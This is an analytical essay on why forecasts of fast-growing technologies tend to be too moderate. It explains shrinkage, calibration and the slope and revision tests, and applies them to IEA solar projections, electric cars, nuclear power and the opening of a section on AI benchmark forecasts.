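# Why forecasts of fast growth come out too moderate

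## Growth curves, forecasts and what shrinkage means

In 2016 the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose outlooks are a standard reference for energy planning, projected that the world would keep adding solar panels at a roughly constant pace of about 50 gigawatts a year until 2030. The world added 76 gigawatts that year, as Business Insider reported, and 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

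Technology forecasting means estimating how quickly a technology will improve, get cheaper or spread. Many technologies do so at a compounding rate for years or decades. Critics have often complained that published forecasts of such growth are too moderate, falling between the fast trend in the data at the time and a slower rate that feels more familiar. Explanations differ on whether this moderation is a mistake or sound practice. It is also unclear how general the pattern is, because forecasters have expected plenty of technologies to take off that never did, and those cases attract less comment afterwards.

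The IEA knew of the solar trend but doubted that it would last. Its *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* noted that the market had grown by 27 per cent a year over the previous five years, and calculated that the same pace would carry yearly installations past 200 gigawatts in 2020 and past 2,100 gigawatts in 2030. Its objection was that this would mean building more than six times as much capacity each year as the world had built in 2015 from all technologies together. From 2016 to 2025 yearly installations grew by about 26 per cent a year on average, though by only 12 per cent in 2025.

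### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at Q₀ and grows for t years, it reaches

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(gt)

where g, the logarithmic growth rate, is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. Growth of 27 per cent a year means g = ln 1.27, or about 0.24. A quantity that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, so a market growing at 27 per cent doubles in a little under three years. Logarithmic rates look fussy beside percentages, but they add up: two years at 0.24 make 0.48, whereas two years at 27 per cent make 61 per cent.

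Most of this growth is hard to see on an ordinary chart. If a quantity doubles yearly for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, and the chart is ten centimetres high with a linear axis, the first five years, from 1 to 32, occupy the bottom three millimetres, and the tenth year alone takes up half the chart. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors, the line is straight, climbing one centimetre every year, and any slowdown shows as a bend. But the step from 1,000 to 2,000 gigawatts then looks no harder than the step from 1 to 2. This hides the amount of construction and investment that the later doublings would need, which was the basis of the IEA's doubts about solar.

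No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted that solar energy had grown by an average of 42.5 per cent a year over 1983–2013 and then supplied about 0.22 per cent of the world's primary energy. Extending that trend gave a share of 20 per cent in 2027. They presented this as only an extrapolation, which was sensible, because extending the trend for another five years or so would have solar supplying more energy than the world uses.

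Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows after a turning point and levels off at a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve,

S(t) = C / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

where C is the ceiling and t₀ the moment at which the quantity reaches half of it. The growth rate at any moment is g(1 − S/C). At 1 per cent of the ceiling the quantity therefore still grows at 99 per cent of its original rate, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it grows at 90 per cent of that rate, which is why early data reveal so little about where the ceiling lies. There is a transformation that straightens this curve as well. The log-odds, ln(S/(C − S)), rise in a straight line with slope g. With g at 0.24, the climb from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling takes ten years, the climb from 10 to 50 per cent takes nine, and the climb from 50 to 90 per cent another nine.

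Anyone who extends a past trend must choose a curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of trend extrapolation, selected from 5,498 search results. It describes fitting a line or curve to historical data and then extending it, and notes that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. The simplest extrapolation continues the recent growth rate unchanged, so it is a natural baseline for checking whether a forecaster expected less growth than the trend implied.

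### Point forecasts, intervals and calibration

A point forecast can give the mean of the possible outcomes or the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For compounding quantities the two can differ widely. If a technology is equally likely to have multiplied 4, 16 or 64 times by some date, the median is 16 and the mean is 28. A forecaster who gives medians in such cases will seem to expect too little growth when a judge compares the forecasts with the average outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that scoring by squared error rewards forecasting the mean and scoring by absolute error rewards forecasting the median, so the judge has to match the score to the task. In logarithms the mean and median of this example are the same, because 4 to 16 and 16 to 64 are equal steps, which is a good reason to compare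 growth forecasts in logarithms.

An interval adds a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Calibration means that these stated chances match what happens, so about four in five outcomes fall inside the range over many 80 per cent intervals. The same applies to probabilities. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of financial crises. If a calibrated forecaster assigns a 10 per cent chance of a crisis to each of many years, crises should occur in about 10 per cent of them.

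Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. A forecaster could predict the same average growth rate for every technology, with an interval wide enough to reflect how much growth rates vary, and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the fast technologies from the slow ones. Lerch and colleagues count such a forecast as ideal for someone who has no specific information, but it lacks sharpness, their term for how concentrated the predicted range is.

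### Shrinkage and shortfall

Let g be the recent trend rate, r a reference rate and F the rate that a forecast implies, all three in logarithms. Then

F = r + k(g − r)

and k is the share of the gap between trend and reference rate that survives in the forecast. With k = 1 the forecast is pure trend extrapolation. With k = 0 the forecaster has ignored the trend and adopted the reference rate, which may be the growth of the economy, the industry's long-run average or simply zero. Shrinkage means a k below 1. A k above 1 means that the forecaster expects the growth to speed up.

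Small differences in k lead to large differences in the forecast quantity over time. If a quantity doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is 0.69. With a reference rate of zero and k = 0.5, the forecast rate is half that, or 0.35, which corresponds to growth of 41 per cent a year. After five years the trend gives 32 times the starting value, while the forecast gives 5.7 times, less than a fifth as much.

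| k | Forecast growth per year | Multiple after 5 years | Multiple after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 22.6 | 512 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 13.5 | 181 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5.7 | 32 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A single forecast does not determine k, because we usually don't know the forecaster's reference rate, r. The forecast of 41 per cent fits r = 0 with k = 0.5, but it fits r = 10 per cent a year with k = 0.42 equally well. If the same person makes several forecasts with the same r and k, we can find both by plotting the forecast rates against the trend rates. The points fall on a straight line that has slope k and crosses the line of equality at r.

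Shrinkage is measurable on the day of the forecast. Shortfall, the gap by which the outcome exceeded the forecast, is measurable only afterwards. If y is the growth rate that actually occurred, the yearly shortfall in logarithms is

y − F = (y − g) + (1 − k)(g − r)

where y − g is the change in the trend itself and (1 − k)(g − r) is the contribution of shrinkage. The two can cancel. Suppose that the quantity that had been doubling every year slows to 41 per cent growth just after the forecast. The shrunken forecast is then exactly right, and the trend extrapolation is 5.7 times too high after five years. So to find that a forecaster shrank the trend is not yet to find a mistake.

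### Rates, scores and probabilities

Forecasters can pull three kinds of quantity toward a middle value, with different consequences. With a growth rate, the error compounds, as the table shows. With a level on a bounded scale, such as a score out of 100 on a test that developers use to measure AI progress, the scale limits the error. It also makes averages moderate even when the forecaster doesn't pull the estimate toward the middle. Suppose the central estimate for next year's score is 90 per cent, and the forecaster thinks the log-odds might equally well come out two units lower or two units higher, which would mean scores of 55 or 98.5 per cent. The average of the three scores is 81 per cent, well below the central estimate, because the score can fall much further below 90 than it can rise above it.

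Probabilities have their own version of the shrinkage formula. Psychologists use it to describe how people distort the chances they are given. *Dissecting Bayes* attributes it to Zhang and Maloney, and in the notation of *Dissecting Bayes* it has the form

Lo(p̂) = γ · Lo(p) + (1 − γ) · Lo(p₀)

where Lo stands for log-odds, p is the correct probability and p̂ the estimate. This is the growth formula again, with γ in the place of k and Lo(p₀) in the place of r. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* uses the same function and explains its parameters: a slope of 1 means no distortion, and p₀ is the point at which the estimated and the correct probability coincide. If γ is 0.5 and p₀ is one half, a correct probability of 90 per cent becomes an estimate of 75 per cent, and 99 per cent becomes 91.

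Shrinking a growth forecast towards a moderate rate can make a probability more extreme. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether the quantity that doubles every year will grow more than 20-fold in five years. One, whose central estimate is 32-fold growth, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm, puts the chance at about 78 per cent. The other, whose central estimate is 5.7-fold growth with the same uncertainty, puts it at about 2 per cent. A set of probabilities that look too confident of "no" may therefore come from growth forecasts that are too low.

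### Pessimism, wide uncertainty and luck

A generally pessimistic forecaster lowers every growth rate, while one who shrinks toward a reference rate lowers the rates above it and raises those below it. With a reference rate of 10 per cent a year and k = 0.5, a product growing at 2 per cent gets a forecast of about 6 per cent. It is hard to tell these habits apart by looking only at fast-growing technologies, because both make forecasts too low whenever the fast growth continues.

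Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared the IEA's annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with what happened later. They report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of renewables, especially solar, were much too low. This is some evidence that the agency was not pessimistic about growth in general, though it may have been sceptical about renewables in particular. Pielke discusses the same study in *Hits and Misses* and points out that the IEA publishes scenarios rather than predictions, though scenarios need some plausibility to be useful in practice.

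A forecast can also have a wide interval without being low. Someone who forecasts growth by a median factor of 32, with an 80 per cent interval from 8 to 128, has not shrunk the estimate, but it will look shrunk if a reader quotes only the bottom of the interval.

Forecasts can also come out too low by chance. An unbiased forecaster will be too low about half the time, so a run of low forecasts proves little unless the cases are numerous and independent. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, counted the errors of American business forecasters in 1953–63. When gross national product rose, the forecasters predicted too small a rise in 43 cases and too large a rise in 21. If the cases were independent and errors in either direction equally likely, chance would produce 43 or more underestimates about four times in a thousand. But the 64 cases came from eight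 sets of forecasts for much the same years, and a single surprisingly good year could make all eight too low, so the calculation overstates the evidence for bias. Successive editions of one energy outlook that all underestimate the same solar boom are likewise weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

### Selection on outcomes

Even a large number of forecasts that proved too low is weak evidence of bias if someone picked the cases because growth turned out fast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a logarithmic growth rate of 0.20, or 22 per cent a year, for each of 100 equally promising technologies. The forecaster is right on average, but the actual rates vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, for unforeseeable reasons. Ten years later a critic studies the ten that grew fastest. They averaged a rate of about 0.37, or 45 per cent a year, and a typical one multiplied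 some 40 times, against a forecast of 7.4 times. The critic concludes that forecasters underestimate new technologies more than fivefold. But among the ten slowest, the typical technology grew by about a third over the decade, so the same forecast was too high by a similar factor.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared forecasters. One, the ideal forecaster, knew everything knowable about each outcome and was wrong only because of random noise. Another, the extremist, had the same knowledge but deliberately added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But on outcomes above a high threshold, roughly the top 5 per cent, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12. The ideal forecasts were on average only a third as far from zero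 as the outcomes, so they would look severely shrunk to someone comparing them with the outcomes afterwards, even though nobody could have improved them.

Tichy, who works on demand forecasts for supermarkets, illustrates the cause with items that sold nothing on a given day. Their forecasts were all too high, because no one can predict negative sales. Similarly, selecting large outcomes tends to select forecasts that were too low. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and checking whether items forecast to sell ten sold ten on average. A calibrated forecaster need not pass the reverse test, which checks whether items that sold ten had been forecast to sell ten.

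This objection applies to solar power. It was one of many energy technologies that people had hopes for, and its forecasts became notorious because it grew. The IEA's flat projection may still have been poor, but the size of its error does not show that forecasters generally underestimate growth.

### The slope test

Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a test that avoids this trap, provided that someone has fixed the set of questions before the outcomes are known. Collect the forecasts P and the outcomes A, and fit the straight line

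A = α + βP + error

An unbiased and efficient forecast has α = 0 and β = 1, and the test is a joint test of both conditions. A slope β above 1 means the forecasts were too compressed. When the forecaster predicted growth somewhat above or below the usual rate, actual growth was typically much further from that rate in the same direction. A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too spread out.

Suppose a forecaster predicts logarithmic growth rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 for three groups of technologies. If the outcomes average 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, the slope is 2 and the forecasts were compressed. If they average 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the slope is 1 and α is 0.10, which indicates general pessimism.

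The regression must be of outcomes on forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz chose this direction because forecasts exist before outcomes do. Regressing forecasts on outcomes would bring back the selection problem, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues it would give the ideal forecaster a slope of one third. Comparing how widely forecasts and outcomes vary is not enough either. Mincer and Zarnowitz showed that efficient forecasts always vary less than outcomes, because an outcome equals an efficient forecast plus an unforeseeable shock.

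The slope also shows whether a forecaster has shrunk too much. Suppose that on average only a share m of the gap between the trend g and the reference rate r persists into the forecast period, so that the outcome averages r + m(g − r). A forecaster with shrinkage k will then show a slope of m/k, which exceeds 1 only when the forecaster shrinks the gap more than fading does. If trends persist fully, k = 0.5 gives a slope of 2. If half of the excess growth usually disappears, the same k gives a slope of 1, and the forecaster has shrunk by the right amount.

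Mincer and Zarnowitz's results show why the two kinds of error should be kept separate. They tested nine series of forecasts of yearly changes in output, consumption, investment and industrial production. Seven of the nine predicted too small a change on average, yet eight had slopes below 1, between 0.50 and 0.87, and the ninth had a slope of 1.30. The forecasters expected too little growth but also varied their predictions too much from year to year, although Mincer and Zarnowitz suspected that errors in the figures for the starting year had pushed the slopes down. For levels, most of the slopes were above 0.9 because the forecasts and the outcomes shared a strong upward trend. A regression meant to answer a question about growth should therefore use growth rates.

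The direction of the average error also varied. In *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Zarnowitz (1983) applied the test to surveys of American forecasters since 1968 and found that they had tended to underestimate inflation but overestimate real growth.

The test remains in use, as in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), and statisticians have adapted it to other kinds of forecast. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) extends it to quantiles, including medians. For probabilities, medical statisticians use a calibration slope. A slope above 1 indicates that the estimates are too moderate, and a slope below 1 that they are too extreme (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019). A separate intercept measures general over- or underestimation. One example in the paper is a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease, which researchers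 checked on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the model overestimated the risk in general and exaggerated the differences between patients. Few collections of technology forecasts are nearly that large, and with a few dozen related questions, an estimated slope of 1.3 may be hard to tell from 1.

### The revision test

Some forecasts concern dates so far off that no outcome is available. It is still possible to examine how the forecasters change their minds. If a forecaster already knows that next year's forecast for 2040 will be higher than this year's, the forecaster should raise this year's forecast now. Revisions of an efficient forecast therefore respond only to news, and nobody can predict their direction from earlier revisions. The test regresses each revision on the one before it:

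revision(t) = a + λ · revision(t − 1) + error

An efficient forecast has λ = 0. A positive λ means that a revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters take in news too slowly.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. An earlier version, his 1985 working paper, argued that following the revisions of one forecast can sometimes be a more powerful test than comparing forecasts of different events. Solar is again an example. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, observed that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations but left the later path about as flat as before. After a few years, an observer could have guessed the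 direction of the next revision.

A positive λ does not by itself show that forecasters underestimated growth, because lowering an overly optimistic forecast too slowly also produces one. The average revision, which is a/(1 − λ) when the process is stable, shows whether the forecasts drifted upward overall. A positive λ also does not necessarily mean that any individual forecaster was slow. If the members of a panel update at different times, their average forecast will drift even when each member uses all the news available on the day they update.

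In 2015, Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed a variant of the test that regresses final forecast errors on forecast revisions. Frydman's *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors* objects that the usual interpretation of this regression assumes forecasters never change their strategies. That is a strong assumption for a new technology, where forecasters are still learning which data to watch. A simpler problem is that forecast histories are often short. Farmer and Lafond mention that the IEA raised its projection of solar's share of electricity in 2050, in its most favourable scenario for renewables, from 11 to 16 per cent. One such increase could simply reflect new information. Even three in a row would happen by chance one time in eight if upward and downward revisions were equally likely, so the test needs many forecasts, or many editions of the same forecast, to distinguish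 slow learning from a run of surprises.

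## Forecasts of solar power, electric cars and mobile phones against what happened

The IEA has projected solar power in its annual World Energy Outlook since 2002. Few fast-growing technologies have such a long record of forecasts.

### What the Outlooks projected

Auke Hoekstra, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the record of solar forecasts famous with a graph. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he plotted the yearly installations projected in the Outlooks for 13 of the previous 16 years against the real figures. Each projection starts higher than the last and then stays almost level or falls, while actual installations climb past all of them. Hoekstra wrote that every Outlook since 2002 "has assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

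The table below shows how large the errors in the totals became. The 2010 projections come from Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026), which compares them with counts by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The 2015 projection comes from *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024).

| Outlook | Projected solar capacity | Actual capacity |
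|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57 GW by 2015 | 222 GW |
| 2010 | 110 GW by 2020 | 710 GW |
| 2010 | 197 GW by 2025 | 2,383 GW |
| 2010 | 294 GW by 2030 | 386 GW already by 2017 |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW by 2050 | 1,610 GW already by 2023 |

The 2010 edition projected that total capacity would grow by about 13 per cent a year between 2015 and 2025, but the actual rate was 27 per cent. A total can grow by 13 per cent a year while the pace of construction hardly changes. The projected totals imply additions of about 11 gigawatts a year in 2015–20, 17 in 2020–25 and 19 in 2025–30. By the end of 2015, only five years after publication, actual capacity was already 3.9 times the projection, and by 2025 it was twelve times the projection. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the 2025 gap had opened by 2015, so the error did not come mainly from compounding over a long horizon.

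In the notation of the previous section, a flat line for yearly additions means that the reference rate and k are both zero. This is more extreme than the usual moderate forecast, which compromises between the trend and a slower rate, because the IEA ignored the trend and kept only the latest level.

The IEA's long-range forecasts for solar power and batteries kept rising. Its 2024 Outlook put solar capacity at more than 16,000 gigawatts by 2050, about 30 per cent more than the previous year's edition and over eleven times the figure in the 2015 edition. Evans and Viisainen point out that the IEA had expected 1,296 gigawatts of battery storage by 2050, but two years later expected 1,630 gigawatts by 2030.

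Koomey compared scenarios within the 2017 Outlook to find the assumption behind the flat lines. Renewing existing policies instead of letting them expire almost doubled the yearly solar installations projected for 2040. More aggressive climate policy roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar, and perhaps the only one, which would mean that growth stops when governments stop strengthening their policies.

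Koomey found this hard to reconcile with the history of solar costs, which had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. Twenty years of installations at 100 gigawatts a year, starting from the 386 gigawatts of 2017, would multiply the total about sixfold and so cut costs roughly in half. It would be odd for annual installations to stay flat while costs fell that much. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained a fixed limit on how much variable power a grid could absorb, and recalled finding three layers of such limits on wind in a model that the US government used in the 1990s. This explanation is plausible, but Koomey did not demonstrate it.

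### Thirty years of editions compared

The study of the 1993–2022 Outlooks by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer helps show whether the solar errors were part of a wider pattern. It separates outlook scenarios, which follow from existing policy, from normative scenarios, which describe how to reach a goal such as the Paris climate targets.

According to Pielke, the outlook scenarios closely projected total energy demand, which rose in almost a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. The normative scenarios projected that demand would level off from about 2020, but it did not.

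The accurate demand forecasts are evidence against general pessimism, but they are weak evidence for or against shrinkage. Demand was growing slowly and steadily, so its recent trend was close to the familiar long-run rate. A forecaster with a k of zero would therefore have done about as well as one with a k of one.

Even the scenarios designed to be ambitious had too little solar power. The highest solar figure in any of the editions came from the 2022 scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050, in which yearly additions peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040, as Lopez and colleagues report in pv magazine. Actual additions in 2025 were already within 10% of that peak, by the IEA's count.

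Lopez and colleagues are themselves optimistic about solar. They model 63.4 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050, four times as much as the IEA's net-zero scenario, and they expect yearly installations to reach 1 terawatt between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3 terawatts during the 2030s. Their criticism that the IEA's figures for 2050 are too low depends on this outlook, but their comparison of old projections with actual installations does not.

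### The revision test

The IEA also publishes a yearly report on renewables, with a five-year outlook that it does call a forecast. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, followed three editions of it. They cover all renewables, of which solar is the largest part, and all three give a figure for the capacity that the world would add from 2022 to 2026:

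| Report | Forecast additions, 2022–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | about 1,920 GW | +28% |

An efficient forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, but here one large increase followed another. Two revisions are far too few to estimate λ, though an interim update fits the same pattern. According to *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021), the IEA raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar growth by over 25 per cent in May 2021, only six months after its previous forecast.

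The IEA gave reasons for each increase. In 2022 it cited high fossil fuel prices and the new policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which no one could have included in a 2020 forecast. But the larger of the two increases, in the May 2021 update, came before the invasion. The agency attributed it to Chinese projects going ahead without subsidies and an expected extension of US tax credits, and said some of its earlier expectations had been too pessimistic. Evans mentions that the 2020 Outlook also gave renewables a significant boost by revising the assumed cost of financing wind and solar plants, which was a correction to the model rather than a response to a new law.

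Even the last of the three forecasts was too low. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* projects about 4,770 gigawatts of new renewable capacity for 2026–31, 57 per cent more than in 2020–25. The total for 2020–25 was therefore roughly 3,040 gigawatts. The world added 280 gigawatts of this in 2020. If we generously assume that it added 400 in 2021, it still added more than 2,300 gigawatts in the four years from 2022 to 2025, more than the IEA had expected in five.

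The IEA's run of increases ended when *Renewables 2025* cut the forecast of growth to 2030 by about 5 per cent, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China. Because the agency sometimes revises downwards, its forecasts are harder to correct than if it only ever raised them.

### The IEA's reply

The agency's standing answer is that its scenarios show what would follow from a given set of policies and are not predictions. The 2024 Outlook says that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast", and the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) repeats the point. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law or in force, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds firmly developed plans.

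This defence is stronger than critics tend to allow. If governments keep adding support for solar over two decades, scenarios that hold policy fixed will be too low every time, even if the people who built them made no mistakes. Governments added a great deal of support after the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the 2015 Outlook could not include it.

But this defence doesn't cover the yearly renewables reports, which contain forecasts by the IEA's own description and were also much too low. Nor does it cover the 2022 net-zero scenario, which assumed whatever policies were needed to reach the target. A lack of policy therefore cannot explain why its solar peak was so low, though the scenario may have reached net zero with less solar and more of something else. Holding policy constant also doesn't mean holding installations constant. If existing policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, as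 Koomey argues, keeping them in place should have produced more of it. The IEA needed another reason to expect the growth to stop at once, and it usually cited the difficulty of building so much or connecting it to the grid.

Most readers also use the Outlooks as forecasts, whatever the agency calls them. Scenarios are a poor guide for an investor or a ministry if the actual figures are consistently several times higher, even when the scenarios follow correctly from their assumptions.

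### The 2025 and 2026 editions

TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that in the 2025 Outlook, solar additions to 2035 average about 540 gigawatts a year under current policies, the same as in 2024, and about 650 gigawatts under stated policies. pv magazine reported that the main reason for the flat forecast was the growing difficulty of integrating solar into electricity grids.

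The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, 368 of them in China, according to IEA figures in pv magazine USA. IRENA's figure is 510 gigawatts, and *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025* (Casey, 2026) gives 664. The counts differ partly because some organisations rate a solar plant by its panels and others by the smaller output of its inverters. The spread is wider than a typical year's growth, so any comparison of forecast and outcome has to use a single source.

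In November 2026 the IEA forecast another 3.6 terawatts of solar for 2026–31, or 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly the 2025 level (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The main scenarios of the 2026 Outlook changed little from the year before (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*). The forecast therefore starts from a higher level again but still shows annual additions staying flat.

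This time the flat projection may be right. Growth in installations slowed to 12 per cent in 2025, one country now builds three-fifths of the total, and the industry expects renewable additions to dip in 2026. If installations kept growing by 12 per cent a year instead, they would pass 1 terawatt in 2030, at the late end of the range that Lopez and colleagues expect. A plateau now would not make the earlier editions accurate, because the same kind of projection had solar levelling off at 50 gigawatts a year in 2016.

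### Electric cars

Forecasts of electric cars have been both too high and too low. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, raised its forecast for the number of electric cars on the world's roads in 2040 from 46 million to 266 million in one year, according to a Bloomberg New Energy Finance comparison that Bloomberg reported in July 2017. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* put the fleet at almost 58 million at the end of 2024, so it passed OPEC's original 2040 forecast sixteen years early.

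OPEC sells the fuel that electric cars replace, so its forecasts are poor evidence about forecasters in general. But the IEA has also raised its forecast. Evans and Viisainen note that its 2023 Outlook projected electric vehicles would displace 4 million barrels of oil a day by 2030, and the 2024 edition projected 6 million.

In the United States, by contrast, forecasts of electric car sales in the early 2010s were too high. President Obama had set a goal of a million electric vehicles on US roads by 2015, and in February 2011 the Department of Energy published a status report on it. The department added up manufacturers' production plans and got about 1.2 million vehicles, the largest item being 505,000 Chevrolet Volts. By the end of 2015 Americans had bought about 400,000 plug-in cars, fewer than 90,000 of them Volts, and the total did not reach a million until 2018. Looking only at forecasts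 from 2011 would give the impression that experts greatly overestimate the growth of electric cars.

### The 900,000 mobile phones

The best-known forecast of this kind is also the least well documented. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T that 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The industry association CTIA counted 109 million subscribers in the United States at the end of 2000, about 120 times as many.

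The usual source for McKinsey's forecast is a survey of telecommunications that *The Economist* published in October 1999. The survey lists McKinsey's reasons, which included heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and the high cost of calls, and says the forecast persuaded AT&T to leave the market for a time. It does not cite a document or name an author. It also gives the 900,000 as an estimate for the whole world, whereas most later versions make it a forecast for the United States. The world had around 740 million subscribers in 2000, so the error would be about seven times larger if the estimate was worldwide.

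The story of McKinsey's forecast for AT&T is too poorly attested to serve as a data point. *The Economist* was writing more than fifteen years after the event, and without the report no one can tell whether the 900,000 was a central estimate, a low case or a figure for one type of service. The claim about AT&T's motives is also too simple, because its local telephone businesses took the mobile licences with them when a court settlement broke up the company in 1984. McKinsey may well have given AT&T a very low number, and by CTIA's count the United States passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987. The forecast could not show shrinkage in any case, because commercial service in the United States began only in October 1983 and there was no growth trend to shrink.

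### Technologies that fell short

Nuclear power is the clearest example of a forecast that was far too high. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission anticipated more than 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000. There were 104. Yet the forecast assumed slower growth than the recent trend. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review*, the number of operable reactors rose from 20 in 1970 to 42 in 1973, which is 28 per cent a year. Reaching 1,000 by 2000 required only 12 per cent a year. Orders then all but stopped, utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, and actual growth was about 3 per cent a year.

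The IEA has also expected too much of some technologies. According to Pielke, its Outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal-fired electricity, which the agency had reduced substantially by 2010. Nuclear generation has trailed every one of the IEA's normative scenarios since 2010. For carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and storing it underground), a 2009 IEA roadmap called for 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tonnes a year. The agency's *CCUS in Clean Energy Transitions* (2020) put actual capacity at around 40 million tonnes, or 13 per cent of the target. Nuclear and carbon capture are weaker evidence of misjudgement than coal, because a normative scenario describes what would have to happen, not what the agency expects, so the IEA can fairly use the same defence here as for solar.

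Promises about self-driving cars were bolder. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. A chief executive's promise to investors is not quite the same kind of forecast as the IEA's, but it is the kind of prediction about new technology that the public hears most often.

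### Shrinkage, pessimism or selection

Three of these cases have a growth rate before the forecast, a forecast rate and a growth rate afterwards, so they can be compared directly. The last column gives k, assuming the reference rate was zero.

| Forecast | Growth per year before | Forecast growth | Growth that followed | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly solar additions (IEA, 2016) | 27% | about 0% | 26% | 0 |
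| World electric car fleet (OPEC, 2015) | 78% | 15% | 53% | 0.25 |
| US nuclear reactors (early 1970s) | 28% | 12% | 3% | 0.47 |

All three forecasts were well below the recent trend. Those for solar power and electric cars turned out far too low. The nuclear power forecast assumed less than half of the trend growth and was still almost ten times too high. Extrapolating the trend would have given more than 30,000 American reactors.

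These cases were chosen for how they turned out, so they show very little about how often each kind of error occurs. The fairest sample available is the IEA's Outlooks, which cover much the same energy sources every year, whether or not they turn out to be interesting. Their projections were about right for demand, far too low for solar, and too high for coal for a few years. General pessimism does not fit this pattern. Distrust of one unfamiliar technology fits rather better, since the agency allowed for a coal boom in the same years that it held solar flat. It also corrected its coal projections within about four years but took much longer to correct those for solar. One agency's projections for a handful of fuels can't establish that forecasters generally scale down fast trends.

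The overpredictions for carbon capture, robotaxis and, in 2011, American electric cars were also made when these technologies had almost no record of growth. The numbers came from targets, production plans and promises, so there was no trend for a cautious forecaster to discount. Nuclear power is the exception among the overpredictions. The mobile phone forecast, if it were better attested, would be the opposite exception, an underprediction for a technology without such a record. Any tendency to forecast too moderately is therefore more likely to appear in forecasts for technologies whose growth is already compounding than for those that have yet to take off.

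## Forecasts of AI progress in tournaments and expert panels

Forecasts of AI progress are a cleaner test than forecasts of solar power or electric cars. Since 2021, several groups have written sets of questions, collected numerical answers from many people and later published the outcomes, including those where progress was slow. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems on which developers score AI systems. A score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so growth is best measured in log-odds, which turn an S-curve into a straight line.

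### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays experienced forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and the scoring rule rewarded forecasters for stating their real probabilities. The table gives the first year's results.

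| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
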